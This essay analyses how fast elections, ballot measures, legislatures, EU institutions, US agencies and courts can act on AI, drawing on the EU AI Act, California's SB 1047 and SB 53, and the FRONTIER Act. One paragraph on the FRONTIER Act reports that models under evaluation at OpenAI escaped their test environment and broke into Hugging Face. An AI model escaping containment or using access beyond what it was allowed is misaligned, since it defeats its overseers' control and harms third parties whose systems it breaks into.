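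The groups' combined spending had poor results in the races where it could have made a difference. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and that they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto groups accounted for most of those losses and spent $64 million against Brown in Ohio alone.

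November was a smaller test of AI groups' political spending. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to the analysis that Bot Mutiny summarises. Leading the Future, the largest network, is funded mostly by an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. It lost the only competitive race it entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Stan (2026) adds in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported also lost. One competitive race is too few to show that the spending doesn't work.

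The industry concentrated on the primaries, when fewer people vote. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that welcomed the defeat of the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts", spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI. It also showed other legislators how much could be spent against them if they write an AI bill, which could discourage them whatever the reason Bores lost. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry less after November.

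Secrecy makes this influence harder to judge. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. If a regulator rules on the complaint after the election, voters will not have been able to take its decision into account.

### Votes and assemblies between elections

Some voters can overrule officials before their terms end. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) recounts that residents gathered enough signatures to put the decision on the November ballot and overturned it with about 80% of the vote. The binding vote came nine months after the council's decision, though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then.

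Wilmington's four rezonings were among 47 local data centre measures that day, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. (Ballotpedia counted 40 such wins in 41 contests.) Ten of the 47 were advisory, so officials can ignore them. Wording may have affected support. Restrictions averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not, although the measures differed in other ways.

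A town can refuse to host a data centre, but it cannot set safety tests for a model that a company trains elsewhere. Newton notes that AI companies can move data centres to other states or countries. Statewide initiatives have a wider reach, and about half of US states allow them. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, campaigners get up to 180 days to collect signatures, and a measure must qualify at least 131 days before a general election. The whole process can easily take a year. The result is binding, but perhaps too hard to change for a subject that moves this quickly, because the legislature cannot amend a voter-approved statute without voters' approval unless the statute permits it. A badly drafted AI initiative could stay in force after it became outdated, as the Delaney Clause did.

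The United States has no national ballot initiative. Switzerland has one, but campaigners get 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and the government and parliament then consider the proposal before the vote, often adding years to the process. A Swiss referendum against a new law is quicker to start, since opponents need 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The European Citizens' Initiative allows a year to collect a million signatures, and the European Commission only has to reply.

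Recall, which lets voters remove an official mid-term, is of little use for holding officials to account for AI. No American can recall a president or member of Congress. Where states allow recall, it can be slow. Californians began a campaign to recall Governor Gavin Newsom in February 2020, but the vote didn't take place until September 2021, and Newsom won. British voters can recall a member of parliament only after specific misconduct, such as an offence that leads to a prison sentence, so a bad decision about AI would not qualify.

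Citizens' assemblies suit a technical subject better. Organisers choose members by lottery, balance them to resemble the population, and give them time to question experts. France's climate convention of 150 people lasted about nine months, from October 2019 to June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. In Bovens's terms, the convention could question and judge but not impose consequences.

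Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because the government put the issue to a binding referendum in May 2018, 19 months after the assembly first met. That timetable would be slow for responding to a particular model, but it is more workable for a question that will outlast many models, such as which decisions a government should never hand over to AI. The assembly would need to start before the decision became urgent.

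## How long does it take to pass a law on AI?

Between elections, passing a statute is the strongest way for elected representatives to bind AI companies. It has taken from five weeks in Colorado to more than three years in the European Union. Required procedural steps take up some of that time, as does disagreement about what the law should say.

### Sessions and stages

A bill in the US Congress has at most two years to pass, because unfinished bills lapse when each Congress ends. This can delay even a bill that almost everyone supports. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate passed it unanimously in December, but the House had not voted when that Congress ended a month later. The Senate had to pass it again in February 2025. The House followed in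 April, by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May, 11 months after it was first introduced. Platforms then had a year to set up a removal process.

Most bills in Congress never become law. The 118th Congress (2023–2024) enacted about 270 of more than 15,000 bills. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from those two years, and none became a law governing frontier models.

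Many state legislatures sit for only part of the year. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one only every other year. The Texas legislature finished its last regular session in June 2025 and starts the next in January 2027. Over those 19 months, the time horizon would grow about 40-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months, or 7-fold if it doubled every seven months. Only the governor can call a special session in between, and the governor chooses its subjects.

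The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle a position and then negotiate a common text. During the 2014 to 2019 Parliament, laws that they agreed at the first of three possible readings took about a year and a half on average. Unlike a US bill, an EU proposal can carry over to the next Parliament after an election.

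### The EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act took more than twice that average, although Parliament and Council also agreed it at first reading. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June 2024.

The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring or policing. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that it didn't define general-purpose AI, because it covered only systems designed for specific purposes. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already write essays and simple code, ten months before the proposal. The technology already existed, so the Commission's difficulty was in recognizing how widely it would spread, which few people outside the field saw.

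EU governments were already drafting text on general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council adopted its position, which left most of the details to the Commission. In June 2023, Parliament added specific duties for providers of the underlying models to its version. By the final negotiations that December, frontier models were among the most contested points, and companies were lobbying to keep them out of the law.

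| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | GPT-3 |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 20 | GPT-3.5, used in ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
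| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | o1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules | 55 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2026 | New ban on AI sexual deepfakes applies | 67 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. For models already on the market when the duties began to apply, companies have until August 2027 to comply, by which time most of those models will be out of date.

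The high-risk rules have taken longer. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set staged dates from February 2025 to August 2027, with most of the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the amending law's adoption, gives the final dates. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The December 2027 date comes 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

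According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise the companies. This was an effect lag, since legislators had made their decision two years before. The lag does less damage here than it would to a rule about frontier models, because a duty to check hiring software for bias applies to whatever model the software uses in 2027.

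*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European experts, conducted in mid-2024, around the time the Act became law. The experts agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will probably depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small, with only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second, but the later postponement supports their view.

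Postponing the rules took 250 days, compared with 1,198 for the Act itself. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the original rules would have applied.

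The same law also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban, which applies from December, after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by producing such images early in 2026. The EU can therefore get from a scandal to a binding prohibition in about eleven months if a suitable bill is already under way and hardly anyone will defend the conduct.

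### California and Colorado

California has tried twice to regulate frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released its newest model, o1-preview. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

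The legislature had already finished its work for that two-year session, so Wiener had to start over with a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

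The legislature took seven months to pass the first bill and eight to pass the second, so the veto accounts for most of the delay, not legislative procedure. The extra year did more to reduce what the law demands of developers than to address Newsom's objection, since SB 53 still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The reduced demands help explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill.

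Colorado acted faster but then delayed its law. In May 2024 its legislature passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Governor Jared Polis signed it 37 days after its introduction. The law required developers and users of such systems to guard against discrimination from February 2026. Polis had doubts when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, but they failed to agree on a revision in the 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with a state budget shortfall. The only change to the AI law that members could agree on was to postpone its start to 30 June 2026, more than two years after Polis signed it.

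### The 119th Congress and frontier AI

In 2025 the most important votes in Congress on AI were about whether to block state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, which left the state laws in place with no federal equivalent.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. A year later they were still pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

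The main attempt in the House began with a broad bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. By June 2026 a leading House Democrat had undercut it (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). On 23 July its sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its main duties, which increase with the size of the developer, are risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, and it lost support among Democrats and safety advocates as a result.

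Events then seemed to favour the bill. OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new containment language and a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for a slower pace.

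The House came back from its summer recess on 14 September with four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Some Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the campaign recess until the House had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Johnson refused to rush and said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and the House left for six weeks. Eleven AI bills had got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

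The FRONTIER Act also had trouble in committee. The chair of the House energy committee announced in September that the bill would not advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting.

The midterm elections produced stronger bills but no law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals under consideration in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

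If all three bills lapse in January, little will be lost, because members can reintroduce them and five months of debate have already made the July bill more demanding. Companies expect inquiries before a new law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises AI companies to use the weeks before the new Congress to check how they retain documents and to prepare for inquiries.

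### Procedure or deadlock?

Some senators blame Congress itself. Faisal quotes Ruben Gallego saying that the way Congress is set up "cannot match the speed of it", and Chris Van Hollen saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier". If they are right, even bills with wide support should pass slowly.

Some laws pass quickly. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades, and President Joe Biden signed it 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Take It Down Act took four months on its second attempt. In one short week in September 2026, the House passed a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use, but took up no bill on frontier models. Members had time to vote on at least one part of AI policy where they could agree.

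The European and Californian cases allow a closer comparison, because the procedure stayed the same while the level of agreement changed. Parliament and Council passed the Omnibus in about a fifth of the time they needed for the AI Act. In California, the same legislature and governor failed to make a law in 2024 but succeeded in 2025. Neither comparison is perfect. The Omnibus amended an existing law and had a fixed deadline, while the AI Act created a whole system of regulation. Any list of quick laws also favours simple ones, unlike a bill that creates a new federal regulator.

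A law can take more than a year to pass even when most legislators agree on its main aim. Most members of both chambers of Congress wanted to subsidise American chip factories, and the Senate passed a bill to do so in June 2021. The two chambers then argued over the rest of the package, and President Biden did not sign the law until August 2022.

Congress had not reached even that much agreement on frontier AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to pass. Trump called the danger a "hoax", and Johnson thought the warnings overstated. Republican senators who favored rules wanted industry to help write them, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, wanted independent testing and opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws. Bernie Sanders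 wanted to ban superintelligent AI. Disagreement explains most of the record of the 119th Congress, and a faster procedure would only have led to a failed vote sooner.

Procedure determines how much opposition it takes to stop a bill. Forty-one senators can block most legislation, and the Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor. Several committees also share responsibility for AI, and Faisal reports that their leaders compete for control of it.

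House members can bring a bill to the floor without the Speaker's support if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but a committee must first have held the bill for 30 legislative days. The House was in recess for most of the eight weeks after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, so its supporters could not have used a petition before the election even with enough signatures.

The election calendar also affects whether parties want to compromise. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that Democrats seemed ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. A party that expects to win has little reason to accept a weak bill in the autumn when it could write a stronger one a few months later. Waiting may be good strategy for members who want a strong law, provided that the president signs the stronger bill and nothing goes badly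 wrong in the meantime.

A bill that Congress agrees on can become law in about four months, which is slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double at METR's latest rate. Disagreement over frontier AI has lasted nearly all of the 119th Congress.

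## How long do regulators need to write and change rules?

Even after Congress passes a law, companies often have nothing specific to obey until an agency writes the detailed rules. The regulator proposed in the three frontier AI bills, for example, would probably have to write its own rules before it could use most of its powers. An important federal rule usually takes one to four years, and some safety rules have taken more than a decade. Changing or repealing a rule normally requires repeating the procedure.

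### From draft to binding rule

Most federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. Officials gather information, decide whether they need a rule and get their managers' approval. These first steps can take years. Economists, lawyers and technical staff then draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews the draft before the agency publishes it. After the comment period, the agency revises the rule, responds to the comments and, if the rule is significant, sends the final version back for another review.

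Some of these steps take months no matter how fast the staff write. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts a typical White House review at about two and a half months. A long-standing executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases. GAO notes that major rules, which have large economic effects, then cannot take effect for another 60 days.

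| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| White House review of the draft | 2.5 months |
| Public comment | 2 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 2.5 months |
| Wait before a major rule takes effect | 2 months |

These steps add up to nine months, not counting time spent researching, drafting or reading comments. In nine months the time horizon would grow 5.7-fold at METR's latest doubling time, or 2.4-fold at the older one.

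The US Government Accountability Office examined 16 significant rules that four agencies finished between 2006 and 2008, and found that the whole process took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. A rule on private human space flight took just under two years, and one on the safety of air tours took just over five. The average is rough because the sample was small and the agencies had kept few records of their time.

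Workplace safety rules take even longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, including 39 months after OSHA published a draft. At that pace, a standard that OSHA started on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would take until August 2030.

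Other estimates are shorter. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda to the final version. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years. The answer depends heavily on which rules researchers include. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), only 4% of the 27,000 rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 were major. A rule on frontier models would very likely be major too.

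### Has procedure frozen rulemaking?

Since about 1990, many administrative lawyers have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". They say that judges, presidents and Congress have been adding requirements since the mid-1970s, each trying to impose its own idea of good regulation, and that agencies now write rules too slowly or avoid writing them. Some reformers have even proposed ending judicial review of rules.

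Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against about 2,800 notice-and-comment rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. From 1976 on, the department proposed over 50% more rules a year than it had before, and it finished about 88% of them, almost the same share as in the earlier period.

Rulemaking did slow down over time. About 80% of the earlier proposals became final within 200 days, compared with about 40% of the later ones, and the time needed to finish 90% of proposals rose from one year to two. But only 17 rules in the whole collection took five years or more, so Yackee and Yackee consider the evidence for serious ossification weak.

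Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the department could respond to public comments by saying that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without revealing what anyone had said. The longer rules improve accountability in Bovens's sense, because the agency has to explain its conduct to the people who questioned it.

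A wider study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), reached a similar conclusion. It covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may even speed up rulemaking, though the effect may reverse as a proposal gets older.

The law professor Richard Pierce disagrees in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, relying on the many specialists in particular agencies who think ossification causes serious problems. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of rules, but the specialists may know about things the count omits. The Interior study measures time from when the department publishes a draft, which leaves out years of preparation, and it cannot include rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court.

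Between 1974 and 1990, the Interior Department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all its other rules. The endangered species rules often depended on complex science and aroused strong political feelings. A rule on testing frontier AI models would do both, so the reassuring average for the whole department is a poor guide to how long it would take.

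Congress can shorten the wait for a rule by giving agencies narrower instructions. The Regulatory Review describes research on the Interior Department in which the median time from a statute to a draft rule was just over a year for narrow grants of authority and many years for broad ones. A law that told an agency to collect incident reports within 72 hours would probably produce a draft much sooner than one that told it to make AI safe. However, narrow instructions can go out of date faster.

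### Rules that bind before anyone comments

An agency can skip the usual procedure if it has "good cause", meaning the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then put an interim final rule into effect, and it usually invites comments afterwards. GAO reviewed 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 71% of them and mostly relied on other legal exceptions for the rest.

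The risk is that an interim rule becomes permanent without the agency answering the public's objections. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 rules, but followed only 52 with a final rule. When they issued one, they nearly always discussed the comments. A missing final rule does not always mean neglect, since 55 of the rules responded to the COVID-19 pandemic and some of the programmes they governed were short-lived.

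The faster process also produced less analysis. Only 33% of the pandemic rules gave information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules that agencies issued before the emergency. Agencies can use the same exception to remove protections. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed them to use good cause, where the law allows, to repeal certain regulations without taking comments.

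A hurried rule may not survive a lawsuit, especially now that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* examines economically significant rules and finds that the ones agencies completed faster appear more likely to lose in court. It also finds that agencies finish sooner when they closely involve more kinds of specialists.

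Agencies can issue guidance even faster, because they can publish it without asking for comments. An agency uses guidance to explain how it interprets the law or intends to use its powers. Guidance does not bind the public, but a company that needs the agency's approval may treat it as binding. The agency can revise guidance as easily as it can issue it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The department did not need good cause to skip notice and comment, because Congress had exempted export controls from that process.

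The rule extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world. Buyers in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, kept fairly free access. Most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers set during training, unless the developer had published them. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

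On 13 May, 120 days after the rule was issued, the department, under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The public still had two days left to comment.

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a company that chose a site in January because of the new limits would have seen those limits abandoned long before it could open the building. Businesses that spent four months preparing to comply wasted much of their effort and would have lost nothing by waiting, so more companies may wait the next time the department announces a compliance date.

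Foreign governments could not plan either. The rule had put ten EU countries in the favoured group and left out the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. In May the department promised a replacement but gave no date. That week Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where he and his hosts announced plans for very large AI data centres. Access to chips now depended more on individual deals, and the department could restrict a particular company's exports by letter.

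The department also changed its guidance quickly. On the day it abandoned the rule, it announced that using certain chips made by the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon reworded this as a warning about the risks of using them.

Repeal may still have been the right decision. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. A slow repeal would also have forced companies to obey a rule that the government intended to drop. But ordinary procedure would have required the Biden administration to hear Poland's objections before acting. The Trump administration could still have repealed the rule after answering comments.

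### Delegated acts and a negotiated code

The EU can update parts of the AI Act without passing another law. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which can amend or add to the non-essential parts of a statute. It normally takes public feedback on a draft for four weeks. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. A delegated act therefore needs at least four months, plus drafting time. If neither institution reaches the large majority required to object, the act takes effect without a vote in its favour.

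Implementing acts set uniform details for carrying out a law. For most of the important ones, a committee of officials from the national governments votes on the Commission's draft. Parliament can complain that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but cannot veto them.

The AI Act relies on a negotiated code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaigners, contributed. Work began on 30 September 2024. The code was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, which left companies only 23 days to study it before the duties it explains began to apply. The process took nine months, which is quick compared with American rulemaking.

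Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Negotiating with the companies gives officials technical knowledge they might otherwise lack, but it also lets companies influence the terms regulators will judge them by. In March 2025, members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that the code's third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Parliament, however, had no vote on the code.

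### When a threshold goes out of date

A rule can become outdated before it applies to anyone. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". To help officials identify these models early, legislators chose to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26, as did the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

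Engineers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of such pieces, called tokens, in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on one that uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding.

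R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which use extra computing power when they answer. Bengio and colleagues call this "inference-time scaling" and credit it with particularly large gains on complex problems. A model that generates 100,000 tokens to solve a problem instead of 1,000 does at least 100 times as much computation, while its training compute stays the same.

EU negotiators settled on their threshold in December 2023. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The duties did not begin until August 2025, 20 months after negotiators settled on the threshold.

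The threshold still has some use. The largest developers spend so much on training that their leading models easily exceed it, and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models counts as training. The threshold works worst for smaller models that have become highly capable. As computing gets cheaper, it will also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, or designate a particular model as posing systemic risk because of other features, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

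### Deadlines and statutory defaults

Congress often tries to speed agencies up with deadlines. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found that agencies met only about half of the deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines set by courts, partly because court orders can be enforced. When an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, often nobody can show enough harm to sue.

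The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that agencies with a statutory deadline finish rules a few months sooner on average. In GAO's study of workplace safety, the nine standards with time frames set by Congress or a court took 55 months, while the other 49 took about 100. But Congress had excused at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

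A statutory default is a rule written into a law that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. The standard example is the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, in which Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 24 and 66 months, depending on the waste, to decide how companies could safely dispose of it on land. If the EPA missed the deadline for a particular waste, the law would in most cases ban its disposal on land.

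Companies that dislike regulation usually benefit when an agency is late, but under the 1984 law, companies that needed landfills had a strong reason to want EPA to finish on time. EPA issued the last major set of rules in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.

When President Ronald Reagan signed the law, EPA (1984) noted its "numerous tight deadlines". An agency with such deadlines may neglect its other work. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study of such deadlines in which officials left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve scientific questions. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of EPA's May 1990 rules, though haste may not have been the reason.

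*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) recommends defaults of this kind for AI. They would be particularly useful if the White House opposed regulation. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, but a default would take effect even if the agency left its work unfinished. Someone would still have to enforce it, and Kornbluh would let citizens and state attorneys general do so.

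Companies' incentives depend on what the law requires until the agency finishes its standards. If the law banned new frontier models until then, companies would press the agency to publish something quickly, even if it was weak. If companies' own safety frameworks became binding instead, those with lenient frameworks would gain from delay. A 1990 law on food labelling offers a compromise, because it made the agency's proposed rules final if the agency had not finished within 24 months. A similar provision for AI would at least put the agency's own draft into force, if it had published one.

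Senator Mark Kelly's framework for AI sets a much shorter deadline. As Kornbluh describes it, the plan would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish standards. The standards would sort AI dangers, such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with building weapons of mass destruction, into levels and set safeguards for each one, much as health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories.

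Six months suits the pace of AI better than a four-year rulemaking would, but it is too short for ordinary procedure. Two White House reviews and a 60-day comment period would take about seven months, not counting the time experts need to write the standards. Congress would have to waive some of these steps, let the agencies issue an interim version, or accept standards that do not bind companies at first.

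### When the deadline comes before the evidence

Agencies in this position often miss the deadline. Similarly, the EU openly postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. Other agencies publish on time with thinner analysis, or issue an interim rule and promise to improve it.

Regulators can also borrow standards that already exist. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt, without public comment, standards that private organisations had written for voluntary use. OSHA got many of its early rules this way. GAO found that by 2012 the vast majority of these standards had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite decades of new equipment.

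An AI regulator with six months to act could do the same with companies' safety frameworks, which are available now and were written by people who know the models well. But the companies wrote them for their own use, and a regulator that adopted them in a hurry could still be enforcing the 2026 versions years later. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring regular revision from the start. EPA officials told GAO that a similar requirement in the Clean Air Act had helped them set air pollutant standards, whereas OSHA has no duty to review its standards.

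## Can courts review decisions about AI before they stop mattering?

In judicial review, a court examines whether a law or government decision is lawful. A judge can suspend an order within days, but a final ruling usually takes months or years. By then the government may have withdrawn the order, or the AI company may have replaced the model the order covered.

### From complaint to final appeal

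A US federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. If an agency orders a company to withdraw a model, the company has standing immediately, but someone who fears that the same model will help terrorists usually doesn't, because a future injury has to be imminent. AI companies can therefore challenge regulators in court sooner than the public can challenge AI companies.

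A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange evidence, and either can request summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. The loser can appeal to a panel of three judges, then ask the full appeals court to rehear the case, and finally ask the Supreme Court, which accepts very few cases, to review it.

In recent years the median federal civil case has ended in less than a year, mostly because parties settle or judges dismiss cases. The few cases that reach trial take nearly three years, and a typical appeal adds nine or ten months. A case that goes through trial and one appeal therefore lasts about as long as a presidential term. During a ten-month appeal, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold at METR's latest doubling time, or 2.7-fold at the older one.

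The US Supreme Court can speed up an urgent case, but businesses that sued over President Trump's emergency tariffs in April 2025 still waited until February 2026 for its ruling. When a national court in Europe asks the Court of Justice of the EU what a European law means, the answer takes about 17 months on average, and the national court must then decide the case.

### Relief within days

A temporary restraining order can come within hours, sometimes before the judge has heard the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. A preliminary injunction suspends or requires an action until the judge decides the case. To get one, the applicant must show that

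- it is likely to win the case,
- it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction,
- the balance of hardships favours it, and
- an injunction is in the public interest.

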